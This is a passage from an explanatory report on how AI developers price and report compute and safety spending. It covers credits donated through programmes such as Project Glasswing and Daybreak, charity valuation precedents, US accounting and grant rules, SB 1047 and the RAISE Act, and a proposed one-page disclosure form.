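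The most likely reason is that Google used its own chips. The rental price of a TPU reflects what Google charges its cloud customers, while the supplier-cost method starts from an estimate of what the chip cost Google. The researchers may also have revised their estimates of chip-hours between the two publications, which would account for some of the change.

Supplier cost is the better basis for comparing developers here, because it treats both as if they owned their machines. But it doesn't establish which model cost more. The Gemini figure depends on the cost that Cottier and colleagues assumed for a TPU v4, which lies between their low and high estimates. If the rest of the hardware cost changes in proportion, the low estimate gives about $13 million for Gemini Ultra and the high estimate gives about $70 million, a range that easily includes OpenAI's $40 million.

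The staff cost estimates apply the same pay distribution to every developer, with a median of about $330,000 a year, which avoids having to value each company's stock. This makes the results easier to compare but less accurate for each company, especially for OpenAI in its early years, when nobody could say what its equity was worth.

Safety figures are harder to compare. OpenAI's 20% pledge was a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and Anthropic's 6% was a share of research compute in a single week of 2026. Neither figure involves a price, so the way credits and discounts are valued doesn't affect them, but they are shares of such different things that the gap between them is weak evidence of which company does more safety work.

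### Would a tenfold gap survive?

One might argue that accounting choices don't matter for the comparisons people care about, because no such choice would close the gap between two developers if one spent ten times as much on safety compute as the other.

For current chips, the prices in the accounts of a buyer and an owner should lie between supplier cost and list price. For an H100, that range is about $1.60 to $6.88 per hour, a factor of 4.3. If one developer spent ten times as much as another, it would have at least 2.3 times as many chip-hours, even if it paid list price and the other bore only supplier cost. A threefold gap in spending could be entirely due to price.

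Safety shares vary less than dollar figures. In the two-developer case, the share falls from 5.1% to 3.0% between the same two prices, a change of less than a factor of two. If two developers counted the same kinds of work and divided shared costs by usage, one that reported 15% would almost certainly be devoting more of its research to safety than one that reported 3%.

The argument fails if a developer reports opportunity cost. At $15 per H100-hour, its figure would be more than nine times the supplier cost of the same hour, which is enough to explain nearly all of a tenfold gap. The argument can also fail for old chips, because an owner may record a tenth of the rental price for a machine it has already written off.

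Spending figures are least comparable when the compute isn't in the accounts. The fortyfold gap between DeepMind's non-staff costs and OpenAI's estimated research compute spending is too large for price differences to explain, but it still isn't evidence of how much compute either lab used. Before comparing two figures, a reader has to check that both companies recorded their chips in the accounts the figures come from.

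## What are the credits that developers give away for safety work worth?

Anthropic and OpenAI give away credits for their own models to support safety and security work, and Amazon does the same with credits for its cloud. A usage credit, or API credit (an API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a model), is a balance that pays for running one developer's models. The developer usually deducts from it at a price per token, not per chip-hour. The announced dollar amount therefore depends on the developer's own prices, and it can be far from what the credits cost the developer or what they are worth to the recipient.

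### Credits and cash in the main announcements

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports credits and cash separately, with up to $100 million committed in usage credits and $4 million given in cash. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* confirms the amounts from the recipients' side. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to the open-source security groups Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Cash was just under 4% of the announced total.

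The credits are for the project's launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners include Apple and JPMorganChase, which could easily have paid, and Amazon, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic with compute. Anthropic hasn't published how it divided the credits among the recipients.

OpenAI's announcements are harder to split into credits and other support. In 2026 it committed $10 million in API credits through its Cybersecurity Grant Program for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*). After attacks on US water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million, but that sum combines free credits, access to its cyber models and technical help.

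The largest pledge came in September. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to help water utilities, local governments, community banks and similar organisations use Daybreak, its AI cyber defence programme. One passage describes the full amount as "subsidized Daybreak access", which OpenAI wants defenders to use up within six months, but another passage also includes training, technical support and partnerships in the total. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* treats the pledge as credits for AI tokens.

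"Subsidized" access also may not be free. Defenders might, for example, pay 20% of the list price. If the $1 billion is the list price of the access, the subsidy is then $800 million. If the $1 billion is the subsidy, the access has a list price of $1.25 billion and defenders pay $250 million. OpenAI hasn't published the terms that would settle this.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project combines government money, gifts from companies and cloud credits. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a fund of over £15 million in July 2025, with up to £5 million in credits from AWS. If the credits were part of the £15 million, about £10 million was cash. If they were in addition to it, the package was worth about £20 million at face value.

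The fund has since grown. In its first round it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The institute lists cash and compute credits as separate types of support a project may receive, but it doesn't split the £27 million between the two.

| Programme | Credits or access | Cash | What remains unclear |
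|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | $4 million | How much participants used, and which ones |
| OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program | $10 million | None in the $10 million | How much teams used |
| OpenAI's help for water systems | Up to $1 million, including technical help | No separate figure | The value of the credits alone |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Up to $1 billion, including training and support | No separate figure | The size of the subsidy |
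| Alignment Project | Up to £5 million from AWS | Most of the £27 million awarded | Whether the totals include the credits |

The table's second column would add up to a little over $1.1 billion. Nearly all of that comes from a single pledge, whose contents OpenAI describes in two ways.

### What $100 million of credits costs the giver

Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At that average rate, serving $100 million of usage at list price would cost about $15 million.

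The average could be too high or too low for Glasswing, because it covers all Claude models and Mythos Preview may cost more or less to run per dollar of its price. Anthropic's revenue also includes sales at a discount. If customers pay 80% of list price on average, $100 million of usage at list price brings in only $80 million, and serving it costs about $12 million.

The ratio of serving costs to revenue also changes quickly. A year earlier, by Tom's Hardware's figures, serving customers took 88% of Anthropic's revenue, so credits with a face value of $100 million would have cost about $88 million to serve, nearly six times as much as a year later.

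There is no comparable public figure for OpenAI. If its serving costs were also 15% of its prices, $1 billion of free access would cost it about $150 million. If they were 50%, it would cost $500 million.

A developer that is short of chips, as Anthropic was, can reply that these figures leave out the sales it gave up. If the machines that served Glasswing would otherwise have served paying customers at average prices, they would have earned $100 million in revenue, or about $80 million after partner fees and marketing. By that measure, the gift cost Anthropic about $80 million instead of $15 million.

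This reply is sound in principle, but $80 million is probably too high, because it assumes that Anthropic turned away average customers and could not replace the capacity. If Anthropic could rent more compute at twice its average cost, the credits would cost it about $29 million. If the credits delayed an internal experiment instead of a sale, Anthropic lost no immediate revenue.

Credits can also replace sales when chips are plentiful. If Anthropic gives $2 million in credits to a bank that would have paid that much for access to the model, it loses $2 million in revenue. If the credits go to a volunteer who maintains open-source software and would never have bought access, Anthropic spends only about $300,000 to serve the same usage. The bank's credits also lead to no additional security work, because the bank would have done that work at its own expense.

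The developer also benefits from the credits it gives away. Once the credits run out, Glasswing participants can keep using the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the credits work partly as a free trial. Participants also agreed to share what they learn as far as they can. The gift can still be sincere, but a company would probably pay for some of these benefits anyway.

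### What credits are worth to the recipient

Suppose a software foundation receives $100,000 in credits and would otherwise have spent $30,000 of its own money on model usage. The credits save it that $30,000. The other $70,000 of usage is worth less than full price to the foundation, because it wouldn't have bought that usage itself. If it uses all the credits, they are worth between $30,000 and $100,000 to it. It would prefer $100,000 in cash, which it could use to buy the same usage or to pay someone to repair the flaws that the model finds.

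The amount an organisation will pay for credits is a poor measure of their public benefit, though. A small water utility may be unable to afford a security review that would protect a whole town. The credits' face value can even understate their benefit. Most organisations couldn't buy Mythos Preview at any price in April 2026, and Anthropic reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The people who depend on OpenBSD might well have paid more for that discovery than the tokens cost.

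Recipients also need people who can act on the results. OpenAI acknowledges that access helps only defenders who have the training and support to use it, and it is running a pilot that combines access with guided training. A utility with no security staff may benefit more from a week of an engineer's time than from a large credit balance.

All three values can be estimated for the £5 million of AWS credits in the Alignment Project. That is about $6.7 million at the exchange rate used in Cummings (2026), *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*. If AWS deducts the credits at its on-demand list price of $6.88 per H100-hour, they buy about 970,000 chip-hours. Researchers could rent the same hours for about $2.7 million at the market price of $2.74 per hour, and Amazon would spend about $1.6 million to provide them at a supplier cost of $1.60 per hour. The face value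 is therefore about 2.5 times what the researchers save and more than four times what Amazon spends. AWS also sells cheaper reserved blocks, and if the credits cover those, the researchers would get more hours and the gap would shrink.

### Unused credits

A promise of "up to" $100 million sets a maximum. An unused credit costs the giver almost nothing and doesn't improve security, but it stays in the announced total.

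If Glasswing participants use all their credits, the credits cost Anthropic about $15 million at average serving cost, and $4 million in cash brings the package to about $19 million. If they use 30%, the credits cost about $4.4 million and the package about $8.4 million. Cash would then be nearly half of Anthropic's spending, although it was under 4% of the announced total. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic announced that existing members would move into a new access programme, but it gave no figure for the credits they had used.

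The size of OpenAI's Daybreak pledge makes unused credits more likely. In September OpenAI counted about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces on Daybreak. Split equally among them, $1 billion would be $500,000 each within six months, a lot for a community bank or a rural water system. The pledge is meant to bring in many more organisations, so the real average could be much lower. How much of the pledge defenders will use won't be known until the six months end in early March 2027.

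High use of the credits doesn't prove they were beneficial either, because recipients have a reason to run low-value scans before the balance expires. Steep discounts similarly encouraged some large cloud customers to hoard chips.

Counting credits at face value can also distort a developer's overall safety figure. The first developer from the safety-share example spends $160 million of its $4 billion in research spending on safety, or 4.0%. If it adds $100 million of credits to both sums at face value, its safety spending rises by 63% and its share to 6.3%. If it instead adds the $15 million that the credits cost to serve, the share is 4.4%. If nobody uses the credits, the share stays at 4.0%.

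### Donated medicines at US prices

Charities faced the same problem long before AI developers did, because many of them receive goods instead of money. A charity looks efficient to donors when it reports high programme spending and low overheads, and it can improve both figures by putting a high value on the goods it passes on.

Suppose a charity raises $10 million in cash and spends $6 million on programmes and $4 million on fundraising and administration. It also ships donated medicines that would cost $2 million on the international market or $90 million at US prices. At international prices, programmes account for $8 million of its $12 million in spending, or 67%. At US prices, they account for $96 million of $100 million, or 96%. In both cases, the charity delivers the same medicines and spends the same $4 million on fundraising and administration.

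In 2018 California's Attorney General, Xavier Becerra, ordered Food for the Poor, MAP International and the Catholic Medical Mission Board (CMMB) to stop making claims of this kind. The three charities faced combined fines of more than $1.65 million, according to The NonProfit Times' *Charities Get Cease And Desist From California AG*. The drug companies that donated the medicines had prohibited their use in the United States to protect their sales there. The state argued that Food for the Poor had no access to the US market but used very high US prices "instead of the applicable, minimal international market prices", according to the order quoted in America Magazine (2018).

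The charities replied that they had followed the rules, and CMMB (2018) cited guidance from the FASB and the tax authority. They have a serious accounting argument. Fair value is the price an asset would fetch in a sale between market participants, and a restriction lowers that price only if it would also bind the buyer. If a donor's ban binds only the charity, the medicine is arguably still worth the US price. The state's answer also relied on the fair value rules, which require a company or charity to value assets using a market it can enter.

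### What did the California proceedings decide?

The charities won mostly on grounds unrelated to the price of medicine, though by their own accounts they first won on valuation. CMMB reports that an administrative law judge found it had valued its donations properly under US accounting principles. Food For The Poor's *Judge’s Decision Negates $1 Million Fine* describes a similar ruling in its case but adds that the state's claim of deceptive fundraising survived.

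In early 2021 a trial court struck down the orders and the fines as unconstitutional restrictions on speech. Food for the Poor took the ruling as confirmation that its appeals to donors had not been false. The Daily Journal's *State’s charity supervision law unconstitutional, judge finds* (2021), however, reports that the judge thought the Attorney General may have been partly right about CMMB.

The state's Court of Appeal upheld the constitutional rulings but cancelled the permanent injunctions against the Attorney General, according to Justia's *Non-Profit Corporations Opinion Summaries*. The charities had not pleaded and proved that they were entitled to the injunctions, so the court sent the case back to let them try. As Justia summarises the rulings, neither court settled whether a charity may use US prices for medicines that it can't distribute in the United States.

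Another charity, Giving Children Hope, agreed to a $410,000 settlement with California after using donated goods to hide how little of its money went to programmes, according to NASCO's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $410,000 Settlement with Giving Children Hope*. CBS News reported that California also sued Aid for Starving Children, alleging that $97.4 million of the $105 million the charity raised between 2011 and 2018 was drugs overvalued at US list prices.

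California's experience suggests that a dollar figure can comply with accounting rules and still mislead readers. Likewise, a developer could defend a figure of $100 million as the list price of its credits, but many readers would assume it had spent that much.

### The US rule on donated goods and services

While the medicine cases were under way, the FASB was revising its rules for donations other than money. In April 2020, California Attorney General Becerra objected that the draft did nothing to stop charities from overvaluing gifts (*Attorney General Becerra Urges the Financial Accounting Standards Board*, 2020). The FASB issued the final rule, Accounting Standards Update 2020-07, that September.

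The rule requires a nonprofit to show donated goods and services on a separate line from cash and other financial gifts. For each type of gift, the nonprofit must disclose:

- whether it used the gift or sold it;
- any restrictions the donor imposed;
- how it arrived at the fair value;
- which market's price it used, if the donor barred it from selling or using the gift in that market.

The last item would apply to a charity that valued medicines at US prices despite a ban on US distribution. But the rule doesn't forbid using the US price, because the FASB changed what nonprofits must disclose without changing how they value gifts. Donors can now find out which market a charity used by reading the notes to its financial statements, but not from an efficiency percentage in a fundraising letter.

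The rule covers the use of equipment and utilities as well as goods and services, so free computing probably falls within it. A nonprofit that received usage credits through Glasswing would then report them separately from its cash grant. But the rule applies only to nonprofit recipients, so it doesn't cover JPMorganChase or Apple, or govern the amounts that Anthropic, OpenAI or Amazon announce.

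Recipients generally can't resell credits, so the best evidence of the credits' value is what similar organisations pay for the same access. Glasswing may eventually provide some of this evidence. If many participants keep buying Mythos-class models at full price after their credits run out, the list price was a fair measure of what the credits were worth to them. If most of them stop or switch to a cheaper model, the list price was too high.

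## Which reporting rules would make compute figures comparable?

Developers could remove much of this confusion if they all reported compute the same way. They could publish what they paid, value every chip-hour at a common reference price, publish physical quantities without dollar figures, or publish both quantity and price. Legislators in California and New York tried a reference price, but both states ended up with a test based on revenue instead.

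### Reporting what the developer paid

An auditor can check the amount a developer reports paying against its contracts and invoices, so the developer can't include money it never spent.

If developers report the prices in their contracts, every concession in those contracts affects the reported figure. Supporters of this rule can reply that developers should also disclose their discounts and their ties to suppliers, so that readers can correct for them.

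A discount means little unless the developer also reports the price it was taken from. A 40% discount on AWS's on-demand price of $6.88 for an H100-hour leaves $4.13, while completed rentals averaged $2.74 in October 2026. A developer that disclosed only "a 40% discount from our main supplier" would seem to be getting a good price while paying about 50% more than the average renter.

Rules that require developers to disclose their ties can also miss important suppliers. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require large developers to file a statement that names their owners. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded one only has to list those with 50% or more. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so it would not have to list Amazon, which has a stake of roughly 9%.

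Even a complete list of owners would only identify who might have given a concession, not how large it was.

### California's reference price

With a reference price, every developer multiplies its chip-hours by the same price. Identical experiments then get the same value, whether the developer rents its chips, owns them or received them in exchange for shares, and no developer has to publish its contracts.

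SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), is the main precedent. It would have regulated models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, "calculated using the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". Developers would have made their own reasonable assessment of that cost. For a fine-tuned version of such a model (one trained further on new data), the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

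The dollar test was a late addition. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi writes that an earlier draft covered any model above 10^26 operations, as well as models of similar ability, before an amendment added the $100 million requirement. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, the change was meant to exclude models from small companies.

Whether a model meets both tests depends partly on the price of compute. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run reaches 40% of that speed, each chip does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, and 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At the typical price of a one-year contract in early 2023, $3.05 an hour, the run would have cost $214 million. At the October 2025 price of $1.70, it would have cost $119 million. Another modest fall in prices would have put a model trained with the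 same number of operations outside the law. The state could have changed the operations threshold by regulation, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation.

SB 1047 also based its maximum fines on market prices. The state could have sought up to 10% of the market cost of the model's training compute for a first serious violation, and up to 30% for later violations. For a training run of 70 million H100-hours at $2.74 an hour, those limits come to about $19 million and $58 million. A developer that owned its chips and whose compute cost only $1.60 an hour would have faced the same maximum as one that rented, which seems right for a penalty meant to grow with the size of the model.

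Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he faulted the bill for not drawing on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities.

### New York's version and what replaced it

New York's legislature used the same idea in the RAISE Act. As introduced, the bill counted all the compute used to train a model, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted only the final training run, priced at the "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" when training began. The law would have applied to developers that had trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million,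 and had spent over $100 million in total on training such models.

Published prices are easier to check, because anyone can look up an advertised rate. They are also higher, by 29% for an H100 in October 2026.

Counting only the final training run leaves out more than half of a typical model's development compute, according to Cottier and colleagues' estimates. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers should count everything that leads up to the finished system. Otherwise a developer could train a small model on a large model's outputs and leave out the large model's cost. The RAISE Act partly closed this gap with a separate $5 million threshold for models trained that way. Counting only the final run would be much worse in a rule about safety spending, since safety experiments are rarely part of that run.

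Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but she had already agreed with legislators to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

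New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains no compute price. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that this revenue threshold matches the one in California's SB 53, the narrower law that followed SB 1047.

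California's legislators added a revenue test to avoid burdening smaller startups. The Assembly committee proposed a threshold of $100 million in July 2025, and a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives $500 million. Under the July bill, the Attorney General also had to aim for simple tests that outsiders can verify when updating the definition of a large developer. Revenue is simpler and easier to verify than a training cost that each developer assesses for itself. That may have helped the revenue test get adopted, but neither state gave the difficulty of pricing compute as its reason.

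Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* points out that a revenue test misses developers that have built powerful models but don't yet earn much. They must still give New York a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but they don't have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

None of this is strong evidence against using reference prices to report safety compute. Regulators can use revenue to decide who has to file a report, but not to measure how much compute a safety team used. Errors in a reference price also do less harm in a report than in a threshold. If the price is 5% too low, a reported figure will be 5% too low, but a model whose true cost is just above a threshold won't be covered by the law at all.

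### Who would set the price?

Critics of a reference price can object that nobody paid it and that someone still has to choose it. The first objection is mostly about labels, since a developer that calls the result a "reference value" rather than "spending" does not mislead readers.

Choosing the reference price is harder. The H100 has dozens of sellers and several price indices, but Google sells access to its TPUs mainly through its own cloud, and Amazon does the same with Trainium. If the reference price for a TPU were Google's published rate, Google could increase the reported value of its own lab's research compute by raising that rate.

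A regulator or standards body could solve most of this by publishing one table of chip prices each year. For chips with many sellers, it could average the prices of completed rentals over the year. It could derive prices for other chips from their performance relative to an H100. To show a trend, it could also value every year's chip hours at the prices of a single base year, as statisticians do when they adjust economic output for inflation. Some choices would still be arbitrary, but they would be the same for every developer.

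### Counting hours and converting chips

Physical quantities of compute don't depend on prices, so a new supplier contract doesn't change them. New York's law now defines a frontier model by quantity of compute alone. But a total that covers several types of chip has to be converted to a common unit.

The simplest way to convert hours on different chips into H100-equivalent hours is to compare the chips' peak speeds. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is 0.32 of the H100's 990 trillion. Ten million A100-hours therefore count as 3.2 million H100-equivalent hours. An hour on Nvidia's newer B200, rated at about 2,250 trillion, counts as 2.3 H100-equivalent hours.

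This conversion works reasonably well for training, which is largely arithmetic. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory. The 80-gigabyte A100 reads its memory at about 0.61 of the H100's speed, so for this work the same ten million A100 hours might count as 6.1 million H100 hours. The A100's price at AWS in August 2026 was 0.29 of the H100's. Much safety testing consists of generating text, and safety teams may get the older chips, so the usual conversion could roughly halve those teams' apparent share of compute.

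Differences in number format also make compute figures harder to compare. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode. If the H100s run in 8-bit and the A100s in 16-bit, the A100's factor falls from 0.32 to 0.16. SB 1047 and both versions of the RAISE Act treat 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike, although an 8-bit operation takes less hardware and is less precise.

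The number format used in training could have determined whether the RAISE Act's original price test covered a model. If a developer trained in 8-bit and still reached 40% of peak speed, 10^26 operations would take about 35 million H100-hours instead of 70 million. The run would cost $96 million at $2.74 per H100-hour, which is below the threshold, but $124 million at the median advertised price of $3.53. Because the test used "published" prices, the law would then have covered the model.

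Counting operations instead of hours avoids the conversion but makes the figures depend much more on utilisation. Suppose safety work takes 4% of a developer's H100-hours, all for generating text at 10% of peak speed, while everything else runs at 40%. Safety then accounts for only 1% of the operations. Hours are the better measure for safety compute because the safety team still occupied 4% of the machines, which nobody else could use.

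When compute quantities are hard to convert to a common unit, developers should still report them, but in more detail. If a developer lists its hours for each type of chip, readers who dislike the conversion factor can apply their own.

### Quantity and price together

Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute because a developer can keep one low while the other is high. Data written by people is expensive but needs no compute, whereas generating data with a model takes a lot of compute and little money. Each measure can also fill gaps in the other. For example, a developer that pays to use another company's model knows what it paid but usually not how much compute was used.

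Casper and colleagues also want an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a description of each activity, the calculation, and a justification for every estimate. Their proposal concerns the cost of developing a model rather than safety budgets, but it would also produce useful data on safety work. Developers could leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, provided the report explained why each activity qualified. A developer claiming this exemption would have to list its safety work and the compute it used. It would also have a reason to count other work as safety work, which is why Casper and colleagues insist on a justification that an auditor can check.

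Once the hours are public, readers can compare two developers by applying any single price to both. The objections to publishing everything are that it burdens developers and may leave readers with a range too wide to use, but that range comes only from the price.

### How US federal grants value donated goods

Organisations that receive US federal grants already follow valuation rules of this kind. Some grants require the recipient to cover part of a project's cost, and the recipient may count donated goods and services toward that share. A university would gain from putting a high value on donated equipment because it would have to raise less money itself.

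The rule, 2 CFR 200.306, which eCFR's *Cost sharing* reproduces from the federal regulations, limits this in several ways:

- the contribution must be verifiable in the recipient's records, and it can't count towards two federal awards;
- the value of donated equipment can't exceed its fair market value at the time of the donation;
- the value of loaned equipment can't exceed its fair rental value;
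- the recipient must document the fair market value and, where feasible, support it with the methods it uses internally.

The rule doesn't mention cloud computing, but the loan of a machine is a close analogy. Suppose a cloud company gives a university 500,000 H100-hours. They would be worth $3.4 million at AWS's on-demand list price and $1.4 million at the price of completed rentals. A fair rental value would be much nearer the lower figure.

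The method also depends on what the recipient gets. If the cloud company gave the university servers outright for a project that needs computing, the university could normally count only their depreciation, unless the award's terms allowed full market value. When another organisation lends an employee, the recipient values the work at the employee's regular pay, provided it requires the same skills as their regular job.

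The ceilings and the ban on double counting are the parts of the federal rule most useful to AI developers. In the Alignment Project, for example, Amazon, the UK government and a research group could each count the same AWS credits in their totals. The federal rule would not stop that, since it binds only recipients of US grants, but a disclosure standard could require each to name the original donor.

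### A one-page disclosure

The following disclosure combines these ideas for an invented developer. Its amounts and prices are also invented, but the conversion factors are the ones calculated above.

| Compute used in the year | Safety work | All research, including safety |
|---|---|---|
| A100-hours | 20 million | 50 million |
| H100-hours | 10 million | 400 million |
| B200-hours | 2 million | 150 million |
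| Total in H100-equivalent hours | 21 million | 761 million |
| Cash paid | $33 million | $1,310 million |
| Credits used, at face value | $20 million | $300 million |
| Reference value | $57 million | $2,025 million |
| Range, from supplier cost to list price | $34–114 million | $1,215–4,050 million |

The notes would fill the rest of the page:

- **Price method:** The reference value uses average completed rentals over the year, at $0.90 for an A100-hour, $2.70 for an H100-hour and $6.00 for a B200-hour. List prices are twice as high, and estimated supplier cost is 40% lower.
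- **Conversion:** An A100-hour counts as 0.32 H100-hours and a B200-hour as 2.3, from peak 16-bit speeds.
- **Credits:** Supplier A granted all the credits and deducts them at list price.
- **Supplier relationship:** Supplier A owns 12% of the developer, bought $2 billion of its shares this year, and holds a spending commitment of $5 billion over four years. Supplier B owns no shares.
- **Allocation:** Hours come from the logs of the system that assigns jobs to machines. Idle hours, 9% of the total, are split in proportion to use.
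- **Not included:** The safety team paid $2 million to use other companies' models. The chip-hours are unknown.

Without the form, this developer could choose to report its safety compute as $33 million in cash, $53 million with credits at face value, $57 million at reference prices or $114 million at list prices. It could also truthfully report that safety receives 5.3% of its research chip-hours, but most of those hours are on old A100s. Safety's share is 2.8% whether measured in H100-equivalent hours or at reference prices.

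Readers can use the form to spot inflated credits. List prices are twice the reference prices, so the $20 million in credits bought compute with a reference value of $10 million. The developer paid $33 million in cash for the rest of its compute, which had a reference value of $47 million, so its discount was 30%. A competitor that owned its chips would report a very different cash figure but the same reference value for the same hours. Write-off periods, finance leases and contract dates don't change the reference value either, because they affect only what the developer recorded or paid.

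The form still leaves room for distortion. It shows that Supplier A invested $2 billion, but not whether Supplier A overpaid for the shares and recovered the money by charging more for compute. If so, the cash figure could be badly wrong, though the reference value would be unaffected. The split of idle time matters even more. Idle machines account for 54 million chip-hours, more than the 32 million listed for safety, so a developer could double its safety figure by assigning more idle time to its safety team, without running another experiment. An auditor would need to check that the developer splits idle time the same way every year. The form also relies on the developer's own definition of safety work.

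### Can prices stay secret?

Suppliers and developers would object to the cash line first. Any reader can work out from the example that this developer pays 30% less than the reference price, and Supplier A's other customers would ask for the same terms. In a market with few suppliers, public contract prices could also help suppliers avoid undercutting one another, which would raise compute prices for everyone. Anthropic withheld its unit prices from its public filing, so it evidently thinks they are worth protecting.

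The public can compare developers by reference value without seeing the cash figures. A developer could therefore publish its hours, credits, supplier ties and reference value, and show the cash figures only to an auditor or regulator. The public would then be unable to see how large a discount each supplier gives.

US legislators have written rules of this kind for other AI documents. SB 1047 would have let developers remove trade secrets from published safety protocols and audit reports. Auditors could still have seen the unredacted material they needed, and the Attorney General could have requested the full documents. New York's new law allows similar redactions, but the developer must describe and justify each one as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the redacted information for five years.

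Chip-hours are also sensitive because they reveal the scale of a developer's research. Publishing only the safety figures doesn't fully hide that scale, since dividing the example's $57 million reference value by the 2.8% share gives about $2 billion for all research compute. A developer that wants to keep its total secret can publish the value or the share, but not both. This matters less for Anthropic, whose total compute spending is already public.

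New York may be able to require such a form without passing another law. The amended RAISE Act lets the new office that administers it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples concern incident information and safety frameworks, so a developer could argue that compute accounts go beyond what the legislature intended.
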